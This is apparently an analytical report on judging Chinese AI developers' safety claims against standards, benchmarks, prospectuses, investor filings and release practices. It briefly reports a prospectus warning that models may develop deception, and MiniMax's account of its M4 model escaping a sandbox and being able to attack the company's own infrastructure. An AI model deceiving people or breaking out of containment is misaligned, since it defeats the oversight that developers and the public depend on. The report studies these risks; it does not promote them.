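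China Media Project then asked three models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, a subject the sample questions place under national unity. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 recommended none and instead praised the government's work on ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some programmes and added government-sponsored ones. These answers are what a reader of the standard would expect, though one question can't show how a model behaves in general.

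### How little it covers frontier risk

None of the 31 risks is about a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping human control. The standard covers attacks on the model, such as malicious inputs and hidden backdoors, and its ban on promoting terrorism might rule out some dangerous answers. But a developer could pass every test without checking whether its model can write a working cyberattack.

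TC260's February 2024 document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, went slightly further. Providers were to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons, but the document had no test for any of this. The sentence was gone by the May 2024 draft, as *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study of Chinese bodies that resemble foreign AI safety institutes, points out. TC260 covered the same dangers four months later in its governance framework, so it may have moved them to a text that didn't need pass criteria. The deletion therefore doesn't show that companies lobbied against the sentence.

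Zhang Linghan, a law professor and one of the standard's named drafters, has said that China's regulation of such risks does not require regular red-teaming of frontier AI and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI, summarises her remarks.

### Which companies helped to write it

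The standard names 41 drafting organisations, 23 of them companies. China Media Project found that ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 safety commitments had input into the standard. Comparing the list of drafters with the list of signatories gives Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, DeepSeek, 360, China Mobile, MiniMax and 01.AI. Some appear through a sister company, such as Alibaba Cloud. China Telecom would be an eleventh if its network security subsidiary were counted in place of its AI subsidiary.

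China Media Project concludes that the standard is probably a fair reflection of what "safety" means in the pledge. This conclusion is plausible for red-teaming, because companies that already keep a bank of political test questions could cite it as proof that they are keeping their promise. It is less convincing for the promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents, which has no counterpart in the standard.

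Tencent, Zhipu, SenseTime and ByteDance's Volcano Engine signed the pledge but are not among the 41. Their absence doesn't suggest that they care less, since their public services face the same filing rules. Zhipu and SenseTime also helped draft the February 2024 document.

DeepSeek is on the 2025 list but not the earlier one. The May draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), leaves the drafters' names blank, so these documents don't show whether DeepSeek joined before or after R1 made it famous in January 2025. If it joined before, it was a small company seeking a seat, but if it joined after, officials may have wanted a national champion on the list.

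### Reading a name on a drafting list

A company may join work on a standard to gain access to officials and see the rules early. This is the default reading for a company low on the list of contributors, since the order usually follows the size of the contribution. State bodies and universities hold the first six places on the 2025 list. Baidu is seventh, DeepSeek seventeenth and MiniMax thirty-ninth. Companies may describe their part as larger than their position suggests. BestHub's *China Issues First National Standard on Generative AI Service Security* calls Ant "one of the primary contributing units" in this field, but Ant was 26th of 35 on the February 2024 list and 13th of 41 on the 2025 list.

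Compliance is an equally ordinary motive for working on standards. A company that must pass an assessment wants engineers who understand the test. The best evidence of its motive is in its products. Under the standard, for example, companies must give users a convenient way to stop them from training on what users type, such as a setting within four clicks of the main screen. If a company offers this in its Chinese app but not in its foreign one, it is probably following the Chinese rule. If it offers the same control everywhere, it may have other reasons, which could include foreign privacy law.

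Companies can also use a seat to **shape costs**. Changes between drafts are the place to look for this:

| Provision | February 2024 document | May 2024 draft | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution about deception, self-copying and weapons | Yes | No | No |
| Assess the supply chain for chips and software | Yes | Yes | No |
| Check data for copyright problems before training | Yes | Yes | General duty not to infringe |
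| Publish a summary of copyright-related training data | Encouraged | Encouraged | No |
| Rules for models that run on a user's device | No | No | Yes |

The copyright changes saved every large developer money and possible embarrassment. Kuaishou helped draft the national standard and began leading its own copyright guide in September 2024, so it clearly cared about copyright, but that doesn't show it asked for the changes. The chip clause is harder to interpret because the drafters had opposing interests. Developers that depend on American chips had reason to dislike a check on continuity of supply, while Huawei and Enflame, which make AI chips in China, might have gained from one.

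To connect a company with a change to a draft standard, a reader needs the company's written comment or a table of comments with the committee's replies. Without either, the reader can conclude at most that the company benefited from the change.

The new rules for on-device models suggest that some firms contributed **expertise**. The device makers Lenovo and Oppo and the start-up ModelBest, known for small models that run on phones, are on the 2025 list but were not on the earlier one. They had the practical knowledge to write those rules, but they also had a commercial interest in them, and the standard does let a device keep its safety logs for local export instead of uploading them.

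Published research is better evidence of expertise, because other specialists can examine it. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Alibaba, CAICT and Nanjing University, tests the factual accuracy of models' answers to short questions about safety. Alibaba, CAICT and China Mobile also support a project on evaluating AI security at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. ITU's *Security evaluation guidelines for Artificial Intelligence technology in ICT* gives early 2028 as the target date. Work on that timescale is less likely to be a response to one political campaign, but a company may want an international standard to match its own products.

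### CAICT's safety tests

CAICT also tests models. In April 2024, it and AIIA launched the AI Safety Benchmark, which has 400,000 questions in Chinese covering text, images and video. Most of the categories, including bias, privacy and politically sensitive content, would fit the TC260 standard. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found two unusual categories, "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations" in a model's answers. These may reflect worry about loss of control, though it is unclear what the questions are meant to measure.

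In the first round, CAICT tested eight models on 7,343 questions. It gave each model a responsibility score, the share of questions answered accurately and appropriately, and a safety score, which also counted refusals as safe. A model that refused every question would score 100% for safety and zero for responsibility, so a company that quotes only its safety score leaves out the more useful figure.

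One of the eight was Llama 2, from the American company Meta. Anyone can download Llama 2, so its inclusion doesn't show that Meta volunteered. The same is true of open Chinese models, so a reader should look for evidence that a company registered before crediting it with taking part.

Companies that do register have a commercial reason. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites several experts who said that firms use their scores to show customers how good their products are. By March 2024 CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax, though these evaluations covered far more than safety. In 2026 it invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates.

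A company can advertise a good score while a bad one stays anonymous. In July 2025 CAICT reported on 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. It did not say which model received which rating. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* had earlier found the same practice in the benchmark's quarterly updates.

CAICT does sometimes name a model. It reported with Ant that 6% of the reasoning processes they tested in DeepSeek's R1 involved sensitive categories. Ant also develops models, so it had some incentive to find flaws in a rival's, but the finding is specific enough for DeepSeek to respond to.

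### Standards compared with speeches

A company on the drafting list of the 2025 standard knew the rules before they took effect and had people who understood them, so its executives could not plausibly claim later that the tests surprised them. The standard's numbers are also more precise than the promises in most speeches, which lets outsiders check them. Anyone can ask an open Qwen or DeepSeek model 500 questions it should refuse and see whether it refuses at least 95% of them.

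But the 2025 standard is one text produced by 41 organisations, and an objection by any of them may have left no trace. In a speech, one person can state a view and raise subjects that the committee left out. The standard covers public services and has no requirement about releasing weights, so the list of drafters could not have revealed what Gao Xi said at Wuzhen, that DeepSeek was exploring ways to limit what its open models can do. Nor could it have revealed Liu Dayiheng's argument against restricting access to the strongest models. If Alibaba made that argument in a written comment on a future TC260 draft, readers could see whether the committee changed the text in response.

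## Comparing what a firm says at a state forum with what it says elsewhere

A company at Wuzhen speaks mainly to officials and the press. When it sells shares, writes to its staff or publishes research, it has other readers, and it usually risks more by getting something wrong. Comparing these texts helps show which claims a company makes everywhere and which it makes only to please one audience.

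### Who is listening, and what an untrue statement costs

The kinds of statement below run roughly from the most expensive to get wrong to the cheapest.

| Kind of statement | Main audience | What an untrue statement could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Share prospectus | Investors, the stock exchange | Lawsuits or prosecution, for directors as well as the company |
| Results announcement, annual or ESG report | Investors, the stock exchange | Penalties, lawsuits, a fall in the share price |
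| Research paper | Other specialists | A correction or retraction, and the researchers' reputations |
| Letter to staff | Employees, often also the press | The trust of people who know the facts |
| Company website | Customers | Complaints, lost sales |
| Employee's personal post | Followers, colleagues, the employer | Embarrassment, perhaps a job |
| Speech at a state forum | Officials, the press | Very little, if the claim is general |

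Any of these statements may exist in both Chinese and English, and comparing the two versions is a separate check. Zhipu, for example, publishes its stock-exchange reports in both languages, so a reader can see how it translates a word such as *anquan*.

The order does not rank the statements by honesty. Hong Kong law makes a company and its directors liable for untrue statements in a prospectus, and omitting an important risk can also have legal consequences. But nobody sues a company for warning about too much, so lawyers advise companies to warn broadly. Chambers and Partners' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, suggests that companies seeking a listing consider disclosing AI risks such as model limitations, cybersecurity, regulatory uncertainty, safety and competition, all of which a law firm could write about without speaking to an engineer.

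At a state forum the incentives are reversed, because reassurance carries no risk there while an admission may annoy the hosts. Admissions in a speech and flat assurances in a legal document therefore deserve the most attention. Gao Xi's remark at Wuzhen that opening a model may increase the risk is one such admission. Zhipu gave investors a flat assurance in its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) that it had no data breaches or cybersecurity incidents in 2025, a claim that a stolen database or a former employee could disprove.

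### What Zhipu told officials and investors

Zhipu suits this comparison because it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and its founder, Tang Jie, often writes publicly. Its GLM models won a science and technology award at the Wuzhen summit in November 2025. Later that month the World Internet Conference (2025) published a description of the GLM project that refers to "our team", so someone at Zhipu probably wrote it. The description cites more than 40 open models and 150,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and presents openness as a way to spread technology and win recognition abroad.

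Zhipu's prospectus, dated 30 December 2025, is far less optimistic in tone. One English summary lists three main risks: competition and technical change that could make Zhipu's models obsolete, dependence on other companies' computing infrastructure, and new Chinese AI rules that could be expensive to follow. Companies routinely name Chinese regulation as a business risk in a prospectus, but doing so would be awkward at a forum that the internet regulator helped set up.

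None of the three is a frontier risk, though a summary that short could easily omit one. Zhipu's spending plan is more informative. It allocated about 70% of the net proceeds, or HK$2.9 billion, to research and development on general-purpose models, and about 10% each to its platform, its partnerships and investments, and its general expenses. The plan had no separate line for safety. Zhipu could pay for safety research out of the 70%, but an investor couldn't tell how much it spent.

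Zhipu's ESG report, which its board approved in March 2026, covers safety at length, and most of the detail is about content. Zhipu gives extra weight to mainstream media in its training data and aligns the rules for its data labellers with the core socialist values. It keeps a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms and monitors public opinion around the clock. A committee reviews the ethics of algorithms before development. These measures would help a company pass TC260's tests for generative AI, but an investor couldn't learn from them whether Zhipu checks its models for hacking skills.

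Five months later, Zhipu told investors much more about that. In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), it reported that its work with several security teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them more than 20 years old. It said it had invited professional teams to assess high-risk abilities independently before it released model weights, and that it offers its most sensitive cyber capabilities only to verified security researchers and institutions.

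The change has several possible causes. The ESG report covered 2025 and followed a stock-exchange template, whereas by August 2026 the models had become much better at hacking. Xi had also warned about misuse and loss of control in July, and Zhipu had begun to sell cybersecurity work. In the same document it advertised a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So its caution is also part of a sales pitch. Still, a customer or a journalist can test a policy of restricted access, whereas a promise of "secure and controllable" AI is too vague to test.

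Zhipu's claims about outside checks are weaker than they look. It doesn't name the teams that assessed the high-risk abilities or give their results. For the software flaws, it relies on vendors and two national vulnerability databases. Foreign customers may not find this reassuring, because one of the databases belongs to a body under the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency.

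Zhipu's statements differ most from official language on autonomy. Xi says AI must always remain under human control. Zhipu told shareholders that AI abilities progress in stages from chat to "Autonomous AI", when "the model undertakes long-term objectives without human supervision." It also described recursive self-improvement, in which models help to build better models, as its technical vision. It said an early form had already emerged, because GLM-5.3 had helped engineers speed up the software that runs GLM.

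Two weeks later TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework, which includes the warning that self-improving AI might develop beyond what people can foresee and control. Zhipu had promised in the announcement that people would keep the final judgment on risk and that outside institutions would evaluate its models. That promise matters more to a reader who knows what the company is trying to build, which a summary of its safety policy alone would leave out.

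### Tang Jie's letter and his forecast

On 11 July 2026, between the two reports, Tang wrote to Zhipu's staff. Outsiders know the letter through press reports, which each cover different parts of it. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026), which relies on the Chinese outlet LatePost, lists four priorities: long tasks, autonomous agents, models that train themselves, and "extreme safety governance". According to the article, Tang also singled out mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its decisions, as a major direction for safety research.

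*Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*, an article in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, translates the fourth priority as "ultimate security governance" and explains it as constraints that grow with the model's abilities. "Security" suggests a worry about hackers, while the other translation, "safety", suggests a worry that the model will behave badly by itself. The interest in interpretability suggests that "safety" is the better translation, since a company that worried only about hackers and forbidden words would have less need to know why its model makes the decisions it does.

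A third account, The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, emphasises openness. It reports that Bloomberg saw an internal memo, probably the same letter, in which Tang argued that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. This account makes the letter look like an intervention in a policy debate, whereas TechNode's makes it look like a statement of research priorities.

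Whoever leaks a letter chooses what to leak and to whom, and sometimes the company itself leaks it. TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Targets Global Leadership in 2026* (2026) reports that Zhipu released an earlier "internal letter" from Tang, announcing the coming GLM-5 model, on the day its shares began trading. After that, Tang could hardly have expected the July letter to stay private. There is still some reason to think it was candid, because employees know whether a safety team exists and whether it gets computing time.

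The letter can be checked against the August results. TechNode reported that the plan put research on AGI ahead of short-term commercial gains. In August Zhipu told investors that revenue had risen by nearly 400% and that its average price for access to its models had roughly doubled since the start of the year. Those figures emphasize commercial growth, but Zhipu also spent 2.13 billion yuan on research in the half-year, more than twice its revenue, which supports the letter. Both texts also include the idea that safety measures must grow with capability. This suggests a settled company position, or at least one that its managers were happy to repeat to two audiences.

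Zhipu's positions on openness don't quite match. Tang reportedly argued against barriers, but by August Zhipu was restricting access to its most sensitive cyber capabilities. Controlled access also works only for a model that runs on Zhipu's servers. Once people have downloaded the weights, as The Next Web points out, anyone with a modest budget can remove the safeguards. Zhipu describes what it does before releasing weights in the safety section of its interim results announcement, but it doesn't address that problem.

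Tang's defence of openness also carried some political risk. On 7 July Reuters had reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to *China's Mythos Moment*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Disagreeing with a policy that officials are considering is more informative than repeating a formula. But the officials hadn't decided, and Xi encouraged open source ten days later. "Technological barriers" may also have been a complaint about American restrictions. And Zhipu owes much of its foreign business to free models, so Tang was defending its interests too. One of ChinaTalk's writers thinks the heads of Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot sincerely believe in open source but doubts they will keep their best capabilities open forever.

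Tang made his boldest claim in June. ChinaTalk reports that in a reply to Elon Musk on X, he forecast that China would have a model on par with Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year. Fears about Mythos's hacking abilities had led the White House to tighten control over the release of frontier models. Six months before Tang's reply, Zhipu's prospectus had warned that competition could make its models obsolete.

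The founder of a listed company can move its share price with a post on X, so Tang's post may be less spontaneous than it looks. China also blocks X, so his readers were mostly foreigners. The forecast is useful because it has a deadline of January 2027, when outsiders will be able to judge it, which they can't do for most of what executives say at conferences. Even if it comes true, it will show only that Tang understood how fast Chinese models were improving, not how Zhipu would handle one that strong.

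### MiniMax's prospectus

MiniMax also filed a draft prospectus for a Hong Kong listing. In it, the company told investors that advanced AI systems "could develop emergent capabilities, such as strategic planning or deception" that nobody anticipated. It added that competitive pressure could lead to harmful outcomes and that it might struggle to keep its products aligned with human values. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI use similar language. But in each case, the harm MiniMax goes on to describe is to itself, through a damaged reputation, closer attention from regulators and lost trust.

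MiniMax's warning about deceptive models may reflect an engineer's concern, or a lawyer may have added it. One clue is how specific it is compared with other warnings in the prospectus. MiniMax told investors that in December 2024 Apple removed a version of its Talkie app from its store in some countries for about two months. Average daily downloads fell by about 16,800, and MiniMax changed some features. It also estimated that the lawsuit Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery filed in September 2025 could lead to damages of $75 million in the worst case, based on about 500 registered works and a maximum of $150,000 for each. The passage on deception has no incident, test or number. It shows that whoever drafted the prospectus knew of the danger, but not that MiniMax was doing anything about it.

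At Wuzhen, Feng Wen presented open models as a way for companies and countries to be "independent and controllable". In its draft prospectus, MiniMax instead warned that releasing its technology lets competitors use and modify it, which could reduce demand for MiniMax's own products. That warning covers rivals and licence disputes, but not what criminals might do with a downloaded model. If MiniMax had been worrying about misuse of its open models in 2025, the prospectus would have been the natural place to mention it. The omission is therefore more informative than silence on a panel, and it gives readers a baseline for assessing the release limits MiniMax set in December 2026.

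The audience affects even small choices of wording about regulation. MiniMax, under the name Shanghai Glow-AI, helped TC260 draft its February 2024 safety requirements, so it knows that Chinese rules forbid harming the national image. But it described the ban to foreign investors as covering content that harms "the national dignity of certain countries", without naming China. It also admitted to them that it could not guarantee catching all prohibited content in time. A company speaker is unlikely to volunteer that to a regulator, even though the engineers present would know it.

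### Researchers who asked for clearer rules

In 2025 researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba published an article on China's AI rules in the American journal *Science*. According to CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* (2025), they praised parts of the system but called the filing process opaque. The regulator often gives rejected applicants very little explanation and announces approvals mainly through periodic lists. The test for who must file is vague, so small teams and open-source developers can't be sure their exemptions cover them. The researchers asked for more transparency and a more structured way for companies to get feedback.

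This is better evidence than most conference remarks because the researchers criticised an agency that decides whether their employers may launch products, and warned that the exemption for open-source AI, which benefits DeepSeek and Alibaba, could create risks if nobody manages it. They also wanted leading firms to adopt independent verification. However, they said China treats openness as a safety measure, which suits both companies.

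The headline presents the researchers' article as a demand by DeepSeek. Employees who write for a journal normally speak for themselves, and their employer may only have let them publish. For a company as small and closely watched as DeepSeek, permission to criticise the filing system in *Science* would still be significant, but much weaker than a company position. A fair summary would be that researchers at DeepSeek and Alibaba want clearer filing rules, and that neither company has shown that it disagrees.

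It is better to quote the article from *Science* than from CoinCentral, which presents counts from two registers as if they came from one. CoinCentral reports 302 generative AI services on the regulator's list in December 2024 and 3,739 tools by April 2025, but the list of filed services was still only about a third of that larger size in October 2026. The larger number probably comes from a separate register of algorithms.

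The complaint is about procedure and doesn't address whether the state should control political content at all. That may reflect what the researchers thought, or what they could safely publish under their own names. Either way, employees of Chinese AI companies can evidently make this kind of criticism in public.

### The argument against a Western lens

Some people in the industry object to this way of reading Chinese companies. In February 2026, shortly before a wave of new models, Chinese industry insiders argued that firms were reducing the risks of AI in their own way, and that foreigners should consider the cultural context rather than judge them through a Western lens, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*.

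They have a point about format. A company that hasn't published a Californian-style safety policy may still test its products, and Chinese developers do a lot of testing for their filings that foreigners rarely see. Cultural context affects what counts as an offensive or harmful answer, but it matters much less for frontier risk. A model that can break into a power company's network is equally dangerous in Shanghai and in Chicago, and TC260's own framework covers that kind of misuse.

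The insiders' objection also became harder to defend during 2026. When Zhipu boasted to investors about its hacking scores, it compared itself with Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that accepts this comparison on ability can hardly reject it on safety. American developers also use the safeguards Zhipu described, such as controlled access and outside testing. When a company says it does things in its own way, readers can ask what it does and where outsiders can see it.

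### Founders who say nothing

This comparison isn't possible for many company leaders. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at nine founders or chief executives of Chinese AI developers and found that five had said nothing in public about frontier safety.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much one founder's silence should count. Suppose again that the reader starts with a 30% estimate that a founder takes frontier risk seriously, and that a third of serious founders say nothing in public about it, compared with 65% of the others. Roughly five founders in nine would then be silent. The estimate falls to 18% for a silent founder and rises to 45% for one who has spoken, so either observation is useful but not conclusive.

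Chinese founders have reasons for silence that have nothing to do with safety. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech, and within days the authorities halted the share sale of Alibaba's affiliate Ant. Many founders have kept out of the news since then. It is therefore better to compare a founder's silence on safety with what the same person says on other subjects. The silence reveals little if the founder gives no interviews, but a founder who talks every month about benchmarks, prices and AGI, and never about what could go wrong, has chosen not to discuss the risks.

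The total also depends on what counts as speaking. A search of speeches and interviews would miss someone like StepFun co-founder Zhu Yibo, who signed a scientists' warning about AI escaping human control.

Personal posts don't get around the problem, because the state controls those too. The advocacy group Human Rights in China notes in its *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) that censorship in China extends to online platforms and increasingly to the design of AI systems. An engineer who writes about safety on WeChat is using a platform owned by Tencent, which answers to the same regulator as the engineer's employer. Writers, platforms and censors can all delete posts, so those that remain are a skewed sample of what employees think. It helps to save a post on the day it appears and note whether it is later deleted, though a deletion doesn't show who was responsible.

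Some of the most important statements are never made public. A ChinaTalk writer says that developers are in regular informal contact with regulators and would probably tell them about a dangerous new ability before releasing a model. A founder who has said nothing publicly about frontier risk may therefore have discussed it at length with officials. Outsiders can look for signs of such conversations in companies' actions, such as an unexplained delay or a model released with some abilities removed.

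## Checking statements against published tests and releases

A company that keeps a promise usually leaves evidence. If it tested a model before release, it has a dated result, and if it set up a safety team, somebody runs that team. The next step is to list, for each promise, what would exist if the company had kept it, and only then to look for it. Nearly every developer's website has a paragraph about safety, and a reader who starts there can easily decide that it fulfils the promise.

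The commitments that seventeen firms signed in December 2024 convert fairly well:

| Promise | What to look for | What is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Name a leader and set up a team | A named person, and papers or job adverts from the team | A sentence about a committee |
| Red-team a model before release | A result for that model, dated no later than the release | A result for an older model |
| Define risk baselines | A published framework with a result that would stop a release | A list of risks |
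| Explain capabilities and limits | A model card, the document that describes a model, with known failures | A line in the terms of service |
| Take "appropriate" measures for open models | A delayed release or a missing ability, with an explanation | A licence that forbids harmful use |

Checking dates settles many of these cases. Hugging Face, a site where developers post open models, keeps a public history of edits to each model's page, so anyone can see whether the safety results were there on release day. Some technical reports come out weeks after the model weights, and some are published only in Chinese, so one failed search in English is weak evidence that a company didn't publish a report.

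### The 857 releases

SemiAnalysis did this kind of search for 857 models that nine developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), a summary of a Reuters story. The nine are Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis counted a model as having safety results only if the developer had published a safety-evaluation result that could be matched to that specific model.

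| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A result only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| No matching result, but not counted as "no disclosure" | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

Subtracting the other groups from 857 leaves 13 models. The developers presumably wrote something about safety for these models without giving a result.

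Seven of the nine developers signed the December 2024 commitments; Moonshot and StepFun did not. The pledge doesn't require firms to publish red-team results, so unpublished results don't show that a firm broke it. The 813 releases without any disclosure are harder to reconcile with the pledge, because signatories also promised to disclose their safety measures and explain their models' limits. But a service agreement may be enough to meet that promise, and the count starts in 2021, more than three years before the pledge.

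Nine developers can't have released 857 flagship models in under six years, so most of the 857 must be smaller versions, updates and specialised models. A small model that transcribes speech doesn't need a bioweapons test. Counting only each developer's strongest model in each year would probably give a higher share, and would better measure how firms handle frontier risk.

For similar reasons, the count is a poor basis for ranking the developers. The nine firms have 31 results in total, or between three and four each, and average exactly one each at launch. One extra model card could move a company several places. The number of releases also varies widely. If SemiAnalysis included most of Alibaba's 470 or more open Qwen models, Alibaba accounts for around half of all the releases counted. A firm that releases a dozen sizes of each model would look worse than a firm that releases one, even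 if both test their best model equally well.

A missing result for any one release is weak evidence because nearly every release lacks one. Suppose firms that take frontier risk seriously made 30% of the releases and published results for 8% of theirs, while other firms published results for 1.7% of theirs. These invented figures would produce the overall rate of 3.6% that SemiAnalysis found. A published result would then raise the probability that a firm is serious from 30% to 67%, while a missing one would lower it only to 29%. Fifty missing results from one firm are stronger evidence than one, but not fifty times stronger, since a single company policy could explain them all.

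### What signatories told CAICT

The firms that signed the 2024 commitments reported on them once. In March 2025, three months after the signing, CAICT began collecting examples for the 43 summaries, which Concordia AI found generic. The website lists 22 signatories, so the average is about two summaries per firm.

A report useful to outsiders would name the company, model, test, result and date. A summary of "common practices" combines what several firms do, so readers can't tell which practices to credit to DeepSeek or Baidu. The summary does suggest which measures CAICT considers normal.

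No independent party appears to have checked the summaries. CAICT, which was behind the pledge, gathered and published them itself. In its July 2025 announcement, carried by the Chinese security news site Secrss, CAICT said foreign participants at the Shanghai conference highly praised the companies' practice, but that praise doesn't verify the summaries. CAICT promised to follow up with disclosure and testing, but the model ratings it published that month were anonymous.

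Still, CAICT went back to its signatories with questions. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the Seoul text, records a single update, which added new signatories in February 2025. A Chinese signatory that wanted to stand out could publish its full submission to CAICT, which would take very little work if the submission has any substance.

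### Who delivered on Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because signatories promised to publish a safety framework. MLex reported that they were expected to do so before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI appeared on the list only three days before the summit, so they could hardly have met that date, but Zhipu had nearly nine months.

Zhipu had not published a framework by 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety twice a year. The index doesn't cover MiniMax or 01.AI, but METR's list of published frontier safety policies includes none of the three. As far as these sources show, no Chinese signatory has published the framework it promised. Zhipu's August report to investors covers some of what a framework would contain, such as outside assessment before it releases model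 weights, but a framework also has to state how much risk is too much.

Two Chinese organisations that did not sign the Seoul commitments have come closer to meeting them. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI published a risk management framework that sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. A companion technical report gives the results of testing 18 leading models against them. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a risk policy with four types of danger and three risk tiers for unreleased models, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

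Failure to deliver isn't peculiar to China. Mistral, the leading French developer, also signed in Seoul and has no published framework.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators. Until 3 June, the institute's staff collected evidence from company documents, research papers and benchmark scores. They also sent the companies a survey.

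| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Framework published | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | Yes | Yes |
| Zhipu | D- | F | C- | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | No | No |
| xAI | F | D- | F | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | No | No |
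| Mistral | F | F | F | No | No |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers. On current harms, which covers benchmarks of harmful output as well as privacy and watermarking, Zhipu and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI. This split fits TC260's generative AI standard, which requires developers to test heavily for harmful output and hardly at all for frontier risk. The reviewers also attributed the Chinese firms' ratings largely to the regulatory environment rather than to "independent safety leadership".

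The grades also include some company-specific detail that is hard to find elsewhere. The reviewers credited Alibaba with a two-layer safety strategy, split between the Qwen team and the group's security team, and with being more open than its peers about misaligned behaviour in its models. They credited Zhipu with building some safety research into its products. Neither company has a public channel for whistleblowers.

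There are several reasons to be careful with the index. Zhipu scored 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87, a negligible difference. The reviewers chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential. Some indicators fit Chinese firms badly, such as participation in a G7 reporting scheme, since China doesn't belong to the G7. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) included the broader caveat that self-governance and information-sharing are much less prominent norms in Chinese corporate culture and that Chinese firms already face state rules. A year later the reviewers were less forgiving and described complete deference to government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the most extreme risks. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing and co-chairs the World Internet Conference's AI committee.

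Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't respond, and neither did xAI or Mistral. Chinese ministries had no obvious reason to want Zhipu to answer an American nonprofit's questionnaire, so Zhipu's reply is better evidence of its own priorities than its signature on a CAICT text. But the reply is also good publicity for a company that sells abroad.

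Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. The index's staff found no corporate leader at any of the other eight companies who had signed. But in August 2026 Zhipu told investors that recursive self-improvement was its technical vision. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a person can want a ban for everyone and keep racing until it arrives. Still, the letter has had no visible effect on what Zhipu is trying to build, so a reader who knew only about the signature would badly misjudge the company.

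### Models that firms hold back

Withholding a model, or part of one, is a bigger sacrifice for a developer than signing any safety pledge, because it gives up users and publicity to rivals. Thorbecke (2026) argues in a December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. Two recent releases give some support to that claim.

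When Zhipu launched GLM-5.4 in late November 2026, it withheld the weights and said it would open them "after completing necessary safety hardening". The developer Simon Willison had to buy Zhipu's coding subscription to try the model, because the ordinary paid interface didn't offer it yet. The delay may therefore have been for safety, to give Zhipu's paid service a head start, or both. The later release should help show which. If Zhipu explains what the hardening changed, and the downloaded model refuses dangerous requests that the hosted one accepted, the delay served some safety purpose. If the weights appear a few weeks later without that evidence, there will be little reason to accept the safety explanation.

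MiniMax disclosed more about its M4 model. It restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version and will provide them only to a limited set of approved Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times. The company reported that M4 had broken published cryptographic schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken, found serious unknown flaws in widely used open-source code, and combined flaws to escape from a sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers run risky software. M4 could also attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, which the company then strengthened.

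Some of this is advertising, since breaking cryptography makes a model look impressive, and Zhipu had already used hacking scores to sell GLM. The attack on MiniMax's own systems is less flattering, and MiniMax could have left it out if it had wanted only to impress customers. A year or so earlier, MiniMax's prospectus had treated open release as a commercial risk and did not mention criminals, so the company's position seems to have changed.

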